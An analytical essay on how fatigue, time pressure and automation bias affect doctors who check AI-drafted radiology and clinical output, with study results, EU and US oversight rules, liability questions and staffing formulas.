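Less dictation could still be a real improvement for a radiologist with a long list of routine X-rays, even if searching the images remains just as hard. In the chest X-ray experiment, changing only how readers entered their findings cut the time by more than half, so writing can take up a large share of the time spent on a simple case. Readers also preferred the version in which AI had filled in the form.

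### Whether losing the easy cases makes the work more tiring

Parikh and Lexa argue that if AI took over some of the easy scans, the harder mix that remained could harm radiologists, because normal scans remind them what healthy anatomy looks like and are useful for teaching. They say a day spent entirely on scans of cancer patients after treatment and brains after tumour surgery would be stressful. Can and Nawabi make a related point about losing undemanding periods.

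These opinions from experienced clinicians are believable, but neither article measured tiredness before and after a change in case mix. Having fewer cases may also relieve doctors more than the harder mix tires them. If a radiologist reads 20 easy scans that take five minutes each and 20 hard ones that take 15, and AI removes half of the easy ones, total reading time falls from 400 minutes to 350, although the average time per scan rises from 10 minutes to almost 12.

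| | Before AI | Ten easy scans removed | Day refilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy scans | 20 | 10 | 11 |
| Hard scans | 20 | 20 | 23 |
| Average time per scan | 10 min | 11.7 min | 11.8 min |
| Total reading time | 6 h 40 min | 5 h 50 min | 6 h 40 min |

In the middle column, the average scan is harder, but the radiologist reads the same 20 hard scans as before and has 50 minutes to spare. This day is probably no more tiring, unless easy scans are more restful than a break. In the last column, the department fills those 50 minutes with more scans from the new, harder mix. The radiologist works as long as before but reads three more hard scans, which makes the critics' concern much more convincing.

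Breast screening provides the best evidence that total workload can fall substantially. *Unveiling the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial of 80,033 women in which AI-supported screening required 44% less work from radiologists than the usual double reading and found 20% more cancers. With a reduction that large, total work could still fall even if the remaining cases were harder. But the trial measured how much reading the radiologists did, not how tired they were. Most screening mammograms are also normal, unlike the scans on a hospital specialist's list.

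A hospital could test the argument on its own staff by recording each radiologist's daily number of hard cases, working hours and sleepiness ratings before and after the software arrives. If the number of hard cases rises, the department has filled the freed time with more of them. As remedies, Can and Nawabi suggest protected breaks, caps on workload and moving tasks to other staff. Practices that pay by relative value units would also have to change the pay formula, because a radiologist who lost ten easy scans and took a break instead would earn less.

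## How tired or hurried doctors check AI output

A senior doctor can approve an AI-drafted report with one click. To catch a mistake in it, the doctor has to form an independent view of the case, notice where that view conflicts with the AI's output, investigate the conflict and, if the AI is wrong, overrule it. The error reaches the patient if any step fails. A doctor who completed each step successfully 90% of the time would catch about 66% of errors.

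### How each step can fail

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist in a busy screening session whose AI software marks nothing on a mammogram. The radiologist signs it off as negative without looking closely and misses a small tumour that the software also missed. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow shows the same bias.

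Forming an independent view takes the most effort, so a tired doctor has the most reason to skip it. A doctor who looks carefully may still miss a conflict if the AI's answer came first and influenced what the doctor saw, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In another of Conti and colleagues' examples, a radiologist worries about a lump's spiky edges but drops the concern because the software gave the lump a low risk score.

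Investigating a disagreement with the AI takes time, because the doctor may have to compare older scans or ask a colleague. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to software more often when its output is hard to verify. Overruling the AI also takes confidence, and some doctors fear a lawsuit if the AI turns out to be right.

If radiologists' attention declines over a long session as radar operators' does, they would catch fewer wrong drafts in the fourth hour of signing than in the first. This decline is called vigilance decrement. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, also uses the term for reviewers who become less careful because the AI is so rarely wrong. If one draft in 200 had an important error, a radiologist who signed 150 a day would come across only about three such errors every four days. A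 break might restore attention that has faded over an afternoon, but it would not undo a habit of trust built up over months.

AHRQ's warning comes from general research on how people work with automated systems. Experiments with doctors have mostly tested what happens when the AI is wrong, without varying how tired the doctors were or how many correct outputs they had already seen.

### What wrong suggestions do to radiologists

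*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known of these experiments, a 2023 study by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with a suggested rating for each. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. On average, they caught five to six of the 12 errors, while inexperienced readers caught two to three.

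These figures don't show how often radiologists would catch errors at work. The AI was simulated, though readers believed its suggestions came from a new product. Nearly a third of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than with software in clinical use. Readers may have been less careful because no patient depended on their answers, or more careful because they had noticed several errors. The figures also compare results with right and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping readers.

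A smaller mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, also tested radiologists without AI. They made 61% of decisions correctly on their own and slightly more, 65%, with AI, even though the AI was wrong in 27% of cases and its errors clearly misled them. With AI, their accuracy was 78% when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested radiologists with real errors from a commercial AI product. Nine radiologists checked 20 MR scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. They read each scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the AI had raised a false alarm, often by flagging a harmless loop in a vessel. The researchers counted how often readers rated the artery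 at that spot as certainly free of an aneurysm.

| Experience | Dratsch: correct with right suggestion | Dratsch: correct with wrong suggestion | Kim and colleagues: false-alarm spot rated clear without AI | Kim and colleagues: rated clear with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Middle | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

The least experienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 false alarms with AI, compared with 9 at the same spots without it. The most experienced recommended 6 with AI and 8 without. But each group had only three people, so it is uncertain whether experts are really unaffected by false alarms. Two of the nine radiologists also said that at work they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an alert they doubted.

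Experts resisted these false alarms better than Dratsch's wrong ratings, possibly because the false alarms are easier to check. The software marks a spot, and an expert can look at it and recognise a vessel loop. A rating of how suspicious a whole mammogram looks gives the reader nothing so specific to check.

Doctors may learn to distrust such alerts. Kim and colleagues estimate that only one alert in nine would be correct in a population where 2% of people have an aneurysm, but their assumptions give about one in ten, or 18 correct alerts and 162 false ones per 1,000 patients. A radiologist who dismissed every alert would usually be right but would occasionally miss an aneurysm that the software had found.

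### Findings the AI misses

Experience may protect doctors less when the AI misses a finding, because no mark prompts them to look. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The test set contained many AI errors by design, so the size of the drop may differ in ordinary screening.

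The aneurysm study didn't test this kind of error, but many of its readers assumed the company had designed the product to catch nearly everything and showed little concern about misses. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers accepted 70% of the AI's misses, but their accuracy (area under the curve) still rose from 0.69 without AI to 0.90 with it.

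AI can mislead readers and still help them find more abnormalities overall. Suppose a reader finds 71% of abnormalities alone, but with AI finds 95% of those the software marks and 39% of those it misses. The reader finds more with AI than alone if the software marks more than about 57% of abnormalities. If it marks 90%, the reader finds 89%. A tired reader who finds fewer alone has more to gain, unless fatigue also makes the reader overlook many more of the abnormalities the software misses.

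### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give doctors a written diagnosis with reasons, which takes longer to check than a mark on an image. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the model's advice on three cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others, despite their training. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the harm.

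In an experiment that Sánchez also cites, wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to AI. So senior doctors who check a trusted colleague's work may also be misled by its errors.

Doctors also reject good advice. In another randomised trial, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors would have done better by copying its answers, but they would then have had no way to catch its errors. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites research on second-opinion systems in which ignoring useful advice was more common and more harmful than following bad advice.

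Doctors' own accounts suggest that they rarely defer to AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. The tool gave many false alarms, so their distrust may have been reasonable. But if the AI had already shaped a doctor's view, the doctor would have no conflict to report.

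Whether overruling the AI improves accuracy depends on who overrules it and how good the AI is. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a majority of the radiologists disagreed with the AI 86 times and was right in 76 of them. In the smaller mammography experiment, individual radiologists who disagreed with the AI were wrong 70% of the time. A majority of radiologists is more reliable than one, but a hospital usually has only one radiologist check each draft.

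### Whether time pressure makes checking worse

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of time pressure and AI errors together. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest.

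Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. Experts with more than 15 years in the field relied on it less, scoring about 0.18 lower than those with fewer than five.

To see whether this led to wrong decisions, the researchers used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 estimates (7%), an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side of the cut-off moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29, the AI's estimate moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the experts could have caught far fewer than 93% of the AI's errors. Some of the 38 changes may not have been caused by the AI, because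 people's estimates vary when they repeat the task.

There were 19 of these harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few, the true rate under time pressure could still be about four percentage points higher. The wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe, but 19 widely scattered estimates in each group are too few to be confident of that.

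The experiment also supports giving hurried doctors AI. Without AI, the experts' average error was 13.6 points with unlimited time and 15.3 with the countdown. With AI, it was 11.7 and 12.2, so hurried experts with AI were more accurate than unhurried experts without it. The gain from AI was larger under time pressure, but not significantly so. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the AI round was always second.

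*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a related pathology paper, reports that experts tended to follow the AI more when its estimate was close to their own, but this tendency weakened under time pressure. Hurried experts may have compared the AI's answer with their own view less carefully.

Outside medicine, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found a similar pattern in people who used software to match faces. When the software was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% under low time pressure, 45% under medium and 44% under high. These differences were not statistically significant, but the software made only two errors at each level, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

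Fatigue differs from the time pressure of a countdown or a hard deadline. A doctor at the end of a night shift may have enough time but lack the alertness to use it. None of these experiments gave wrong AI advice to doctors after a night shift or a full day's work. The claim that tired doctors catch fewer AI errors is an inference from how fatigue affects their reading without AI and from monitoring research outside medicine. It is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

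Researchers could measure how fatigue affects checking by having the same senior doctors check AI drafts with known errors at the start of a day and again after a night on call. To detect a fall from 80% to 65% in the share of errors caught, they would need about 140 errors in each condition, or ten for each of 14 doctors.

### Whether AI helps tired doctors

Colonoscopy studies have compared how much AI helps at different times of the working day. During a colonoscopy, the doctor slowly withdraws a camera from the bowel while looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The table shows how much AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, in percentage points.

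| Study | Earlier and later periods | Gain from AI, earlier | Gain from AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Wuhan | Start and end of each half-day | 9.2 points | 16.4 points |
| *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* | Before and after noon | 11.0 points | 15.6 points |
| Huang and colleagues, Montreal | First three procedures and later ones | 10.5 points | −1.0 points |

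The most encouraging result comes from Wuhan. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,780 colonoscopies from two randomised trials. Without AI, doctors found adenomas in 13.7% of patients early in a half-day session and 5.7% late in one. With AI, the rates were 23.0% and 22.1%. The trials randomised the use of AI but not the time of day, and patients in late sessions came more often because of symptoms and less often for screening.

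Most of the protection may have come from making tired doctors slow down rather than from finding growths for them. The trials tested two tools, one that marked growths on the screen and one that monitored how fast the doctor withdrew the camera. With the marking tool alone, detection still fell from 25.3% to 14.7%, although the drop was not quite statistically significant. With the speed monitor alone, detection stayed at about 20%.

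*Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* also reports a larger gain from AI later in the day, though the difference between morning and afternoon was small. Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, found the opposite in 1,700 procedures in Montreal. Detection with AI fell from 49.9% in a doctor's first three procedures of the day to 39.9% in later ones. Without AI, it stayed at about 40% all day. The researchers suspect that doctors stopped responding to repeated alerts, but did not report how often doctors ignored alerts.

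In Montreal, doctors working without AI did not get worse during the day, so the AI had no decline to prevent. It may help most where doctors' performance falls as they tire.

These studies are useful evidence for AI that flags findings while a doctor is looking, but less useful for judging how doctors approve finished reports. A colonoscopist is already looking at the bowel when an alert appears and can dismiss a false one in seconds, whereas a tired radiologist given a draft report has to start searching the images to check it.

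### Safeguards and the time they take

A department can ask doctors to read each scan before they see the AI's answer. Conti and colleagues note that radiologists in the Swedish screening trial read each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them. The trial still reduced reading work by 44%, because only the mammograms the AI selected went to a second reader. In the completed trial, according to Sánchez, cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). The trial did not compare reading orders, so it doesn't show how much reading the scans first without AI contributed to these results.

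Reading a scan before looking at the AI's marks adds more time in departments that use AI to speed up each reading. In the aneurysm study, readers looked at the marks first, and the most experienced took 118 seconds per scan, compared with 154 without AI. If they had read each scan unaided and then spent 22 seconds on the marks, as in an older CT study, they would have taken about 176 seconds. Over 50 scans, reading first would add about 48 minutes.

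Doctors who have committed to an answer may also ignore good advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) tested professionals on dermatology cases. Misleading AI lowered their accuracy from 51.0% to 43.9%, a much smaller loss than in the mammography experiments. On average, they kept a correct first answer 85% of the time when the AI contradicted it. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time.

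A doctor can check the AI's stated confidence at a glance, but this helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 94 radiographers and students first judged bone X-rays themselves, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when it was wrong, so reading the X-ray first and seeing the AI's confidence did not solve the problem.

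Explanations have also done little to help doctors catch AI errors, and they take time to read. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors given a misleading answer did no better after also seeing the model's reasoning. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* found that clinicians followed the AI's advice 86% of the time on average, even when it was wrong. More experienced clinicians followed it more often, the reverse of the usual pattern, but the study had only ten participants.

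Hospitals could also insert known errors into the drafts that doctors check. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that used this method. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays with AI results, 12 of which the researchers had made wrong. In daily work, hospitals could use planted errors to measure the share that each department catches, and the errors might keep doctors alert by being less rare. A hospital could test whether planted errors also improve the detection of real ones by comparing departments that use them with departments that don't.

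Checking three drafts with planted errors per shift, at 160 seconds each, would take only eight minutes. After 20 shifts, a department with a catch rate of about 80% could estimate that rate to within roughly ten percentage points. To learn whether fatigue affects the rate, it would have to spread the planted errors across the day and night and collect enough for each period. It would also need a reliable way to remove any missed errors before the reports reached patients' records.

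## Rules and liability that assign the final check to a doctor

The FDA, the EU and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). European and American rules on AI oversight mostly cover whether a qualified person can overrule the software, and include little about how tired or busy that person may be. They do not require hospitals to measure how many AI errors their doctors catch.

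### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU's AI Act classes most diagnostic software as high-risk. *Article 14*, the Act's main rule on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk software so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Developers must also help the people overseeing it to stay aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support".

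Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed both until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Software already in use by then will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that the Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, so Article 14 may never apply to it in full.

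The duties already in force are weaker. Hospitals must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a requirement the July amendment softened. EU device law also applies, but it has no specific requirement for human oversight, according to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a radiology case study.

In the United States, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for doctors isn't regulated as a medical device. One condition, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is that the doctor can independently review the basis for the software's advice. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exemption, so a program that drafts findings from an X-ray is a device even if a radiologist carefully checks the draft. The guidance isn't legally binding, and Medicare's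 payment rules probably do more to keep senior radiologists signing reports.

The FDA regulates software for urgent decisions because the doctor is unlikely to have enough time to review its reasoning, but this regulation doesn't give the doctor more time. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. One of the FDA's examples is predicting whether a patient will have a heart problem within the next 24 hours. A radiologist with 60 routine drafts waiting is also short of time, though no single case is urgent.

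The AI Act doesn't cover hospitals in Great Britain, but professional guidance there makes the same assumption. The Medical Protection Society (2025) writes that most current frameworks, including its own, rely on a clinician to supervise, validate and sign off the AI's output. It questions that reliance because its experience of legal cases shows that clinicians make mistakes too. Its framework is advice from a defence organisation and has no legal force.

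None of these European or American texts sets a minimum time per review, a maximum number of reviews or a rest period for the reviewer. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a cancer diagnosis. Article 26 leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the text doesn't specify how much is enough.

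*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A hospital with a trained radiologist and a working override button could pass a checklist even if that radiologist missed most of the software's errors at five in the morning. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts too much of the duty on developers and neglects the context in which people use the software. A developer can warn about automation bias in the manual but doesn't control the hospital's night rota.

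### Why critics consider the doctor's check weak

*Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a *Lancet* viewpoint in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call human oversight of AI more symbolic than protective. They argue that AI can amplify existing inequalities on a huge scale, that a single reviewer is unlikely to notice harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, and that clinicians work under too much pressure to question the software properly. To support the last point, they cite studies in which clinicians deferred to AI despite conflicting evidence, and the very large patient loads in many poorer countries.

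More time and rest would help only with the pressure on clinicians. Even a rested radiologist can't tell from a single scan that the software misses more cancers in one group of women than in another. To detect that, the hospital would have to compare results across thousands of patients. One of the viewpoint's remedies is "co-reasoning", in which the AI's output is one contribution to a clinical discussion. That might improve decisions, but it would take up more of clinicians' time, which is already short.

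In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, the legal scholar Price (2025) argues that regulators and hospitals leave much of the work of making AI safe to individual clinicians, who are poorly prepared for it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarizes his evidence. An algorithm for detecting pneumonia worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. Fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial makeup of their data. Clinicians often fail to spot flaws in models, even with tools meant to expose them, and most are too rushed to look closely.

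Price adds that the right doctor is often unavailable. In an interview with the University of Michigan Law School, he describes a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check it, which makes it useless in places without ophthalmologists. For now, he wants hospitals to define exactly what the doctor is supposed to check. Eventually, he wants regulators to test AI as an independent tool and experts to audit random samples of its work.

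His pneumonia example supports audits, because a fall in accuracy at a new hospital is easier to see in a large sample than in one patient's X-ray. But it is also a reason for caution about independent AI, since such a failure could go unnoticed longest in a clinic with no specialists.

A third argument, made in *JAMA Health Forum* by Christopher Myers and two colleagues, is that AI imposes "an immense, almost superhuman, burden" on doctors, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*. Hospitals adopt the software faster than lawmakers can regulate it, and it rarely shows how it reached its answer. Doctors have to avoid trusting it when it is wrong or ignoring it when it is right, and they usually don't know which is the case. Myers and his colleagues expect the extra work to worsen burnout. That is plausible, but the surveys of Chinese radiologists don't establish it, and the checklists that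 Myers's team recommends would also take time.

The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians say that AI must stay in a supportive role, according to Advisory Board (2026). Some critics would remove the doctor from certain decisions. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA* predicts that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical tasks by 2030. According to Medical Economics, the essay also claims that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors, adding a doctor makes the result worse.

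A check can do more harm than good even when the reviewer is fairly good. Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI drafts contain an important error and the radiologist corrects 10 of them. If she also introduces errors of similar importance into more than 10 of the 980 correct drafts, or about 1%, she adds more errors than she removes. Still, the comparisons in the essay include simulated examinations and diagnostic puzzles, and two of its four writers are a venture capitalist and the chief executive of a health company. Its claim needs to be tested on ordinary patients, separately for each task.

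### What one radiologist would need

A commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* proposes a more practical test of whether oversight is real. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists the test's four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The table applies them to a radiologist who signs AI drafts.

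| Condition | What she needs | Where the AI Act covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To know which findings the software tends to miss, including after an update | Articles 14 and 26 |
| Time | To be able to search the images herself | Not mentioned, unless it counts as "necessary support" |
| Authority | To be free to reject a draft, even if this delays the list | Articles 14 and 26 |
| Ability to intervene | To be able to correct a report before anyone acts on it, and to stop faulty software | Article 14 |

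Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist 300 AI-drafted X-ray reports to sign in eight hours. She has 96 seconds for each, whereas radiologists in the Chicago study took 160 seconds with AI drafts. She may know the software well and have full authority to overrule it, but she can do so only when she notices an error.

A radiologist's authority to reject a draft report may also be weaker than it looks. If rejecting it means dictating a new report and missing her target, she has a reason to let doubtful wording stand. If emergency doctors can see the draft before she signs it, they may have sent the patient home by the time she corrects it. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, says that overseers must have the authority and technical means to switch the system off. A radiologist working alone at night would need to know that the hospital will support her if she switches it off,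 and that the department can manage without it until morning.

*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* refers to "cognitive space" where the commentary refers to time. The broader term is more useful because it also covers fatigue and interruptions. Cognitive space is also the hardest condition for a hospital to meet. Training certificates and override buttons are fairly cheap, but giving radiologists time to review means paying for more of them or accepting fewer reports.

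### How liability changes what doctors do

A doctor can get into legal trouble by rejecting an AI's advice or by following it. HealthExec's *How to avoid malpractice suits stemming from AI utilization—or lack thereof* summarises an earlier *JAMA* analysis by Price and colleagues. A patient who comes to harm has a stronger case if the AI recommended standard care and the doctor chose something more personalised, or if the AI recommended something unusual and the doctor followed it. Standard care is therefore the legally safest choice, whatever the software recommends. This protects patients from strange advice, but discourages doctors from using AI where it could improve on normal practice.

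Radiologists more often face this difficulty over a finding than over a treatment. If a radiologist dismisses a correct alert, the hospital may have a permanent record that the software flagged what she missed. An unnecessary follow-up scan is much less likely to end in court. Some radiologists in the aneurysm experiment felt this pressure. At the alert rates estimated in the experiment, following up every alert would produce about nine unnecessary scans for each useful one, and a colleague would have to read them all.

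Myers and his colleagues cite research in which people consistently considered the physician more liable than the hospital, the software company or the regulator when AI contributed to harm. These are opinions rather than verdicts, but doctors may practise defensively because of whom they expect a jury to blame.

Patients have similar expectations. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 prostate cancer patients at a Belgian hospital about a hypothetical AI tool. Of the patients, 45.1% would use it, 45.1% were unsure and 9.8% would not. Among the 28 who were unsure or unwilling, 48% were highly concerned about accountability and errors. In interviews, patients consistently held doctors responsible, and a radiologist described being liable for a system that radiologists can't modify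 or audit. The percentages are only a rough guide because the survey was small and more than two thirds of the patients had no experience of AI in diagnosis.

### The case for keeping a named doctor responsible

A harmed patient needs someone who can explain what happened and put it right. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to identify who is answerable for an important AI-assisted decision and ask a person to reconsider it. One of the Belgian patients likewise said, "There has to be a physician behind it." In an international survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for a specialist to oversee AI in endoscopy.

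A doctor may also have information that the software lacks, such as that the patient had surgery last month or that the hospital's old scanner produces a misleading shadow. Software can also be wrong without indicating any uncertainty. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist told Koshmanova and colleagues. Developers can reduce this problem. In the radiology case study on EU device law, a partly autonomous system for prostate scans sends uncertain cases to a radiologist. But the system can miss uncertain cases, so its users must also look out for poor images and implausible results.

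These are good reasons to have a responsible doctor, but they don't all require that doctor to check every output. Hospital laboratories release many routine blood results without a doctor looking at each one, and a named specialist is still responsible for the laboratory. A senior radiologist could be responsible for an AI service in a similar way, by auditing samples and dealing with complaints. This would preserve accountability but catch fewer of the errors that someone could notice only by looking at the individual scan.

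Doctors who are responsible for each report also need to keep the skill to check it. AHRQ warns that radiologists who rely on AI may gradually become less proficient at reading scans without it. A hospital that wants the responsible doctor to still be an effective check in ten years would have to let its radiologists read some scans unaided.

### Sharing responsibility with hospitals and developers

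*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party controls. Developers would be responsible for stating the software's limits and testing updates, hospitals for local evaluation, training and monitoring, and doctors for interpreting the output in light of the patient's condition. *Beyond Automation* similarly objects to making whoever signs off at the end of the process responsible, and recommends that hospitals give doctors the time and authority to challenge the software.

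Suppose an update makes drafting software worse at finding small collapsed lungs, and the radiologist with 300 drafts misses one that the software also missed. She is the obvious person to blame because she signed the report. Under a shared scheme, a court would also ask whether the developer tested the update, whether the hospital noticed the change and whether a competent radiologist would have found the problem in 96 seconds. If she had plenty of time but dismissed a correct alert without looking at the scan, she would still bear most of the responsibility. The scheme handles both cases better than a rule that always blames the signer.

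Dividing liability would be harder in practice. Price writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that the errors of medical AI often go unnoticed and that hospitals have no obvious way to share what they learn. No one can divide responsibility for an error until it is found. Small hospitals may also lack the staff to evaluate software themselves, as Price acknowledges, so making them liable could stop them from using it.

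Record retention is another obstacle. Article 26 will require hospitals to keep logs from high-risk software for at least six months, unless other laws require longer. A missed cancer may take years to come to light. By then, a hospital that kept the logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the evidence of which software version wrote the draft, while the radiologist's signed report would still be on file.

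Sharing liability doesn't change a doctor's working day unless it changes what hospitals do. A hospital that pays for errors caused by its own quotas has a reason to lower those quotas, but the incentive is weak if an insurer pays the claim and charges the same premium whatever the quota. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* calls for hospitals to specify in advance who reviews AI-assisted decisions, when, with what information and with what power to reverse them. If hospitals also had to record how many drafts each reviewer received per shift, an injured patient could show whether the doctor had a realistic chance of catching the error.

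## How to divide work among AI, trainees and senior doctors

Before a hospital buys drafting software, it can estimate whether its senior doctors will have time to check the drafts. If they won't, the hospital can give some of the checking to trainees or let the software handle some cases alone. Either choice may save less of the senior doctors' time than it appears to, and both let errors through in new ways.

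### How much senior time checking takes

A simple formula gives the senior time a department needs each day:

Senior minutes needed = N × [f × t_full + (1 − f) × t_check]

N is the number of drafts, and f is the share that a senior doctor has to work through in full. Working through a case in full takes t_full minutes, and an ordinary check takes t_check minutes.

In a hypothetical department, software drafts 400 reports a day. One in ten needs 12 minutes of full work by a senior doctor, and the rest need a three-minute check. The full work takes 480 minutes and the checks take 1,080, so the department needs 26 hours of senior time a day.

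Suppose three senior radiologists have six protected hours each, or 1,080 minutes in total. The full work takes 480 of those minutes, which leaves 600 for 360 checks, or about 1.7 minutes each. A fourth senior would raise that to about 2.7 minutes.

If a fifth of the drafts needed full work instead of a tenth, the total would rise to 32 hours. But the seniors decide which drafts need full work, and when they are short of time they can finish the list by choosing fewer. A low f in the records may therefore mean that the drafts were good or that the doctors were rushed.

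The result also depends heavily on t_check. Three minutes is close to the 160 seconds that Chicago radiologists took per X-ray with an AI draft. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, recorded much shorter times in Singapore. Eight experienced radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, then reported the same X-rays with AI-suggested findings after a four-week break. The median time fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for X-rays that the software classed as normal.

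With 32-second checks, the department in the example would need only about 11 hours of senior time, leaving it seven hours to spare instead of eight hours short. But Sridharan and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study can't show how many errors the quick checks missed. The radiologists had also seen every X-ray before, and a CT scan takes far longer to search.

### How many errors get past the check

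A second formula estimates how many wrong drafts reach patients:

Missed AI errors = N × e × (1 − c)

Here e is the share of drafts with an important error, and c is the catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewing doctor corrects. If 2% of the 400 drafts have an important error, the seniors have eight errors to find each day. A catch rate of 80% leaves 1.6 errors a day, and a catch rate of 50% leaves four.

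The two formulas are connected because the catch rate, c, may fall as t_check falls. A radiologist with less time searches less of the image and has less chance to look into a doubt. In the 2015 speed experiment, radiologists missed far more on CT scans when they read twice as fast, but they were working without AI drafts. In the laboratory, viewing chest X-rays for longer than four seconds made little difference. Shorter checks may therefore reduce the catch rate only slightly for simple X-rays but steeply for CT scans. How the catch rate changes with checking time is unknown for AI drafts, so a hospital that cuts the time per check can't predict how many more errors it will miss.

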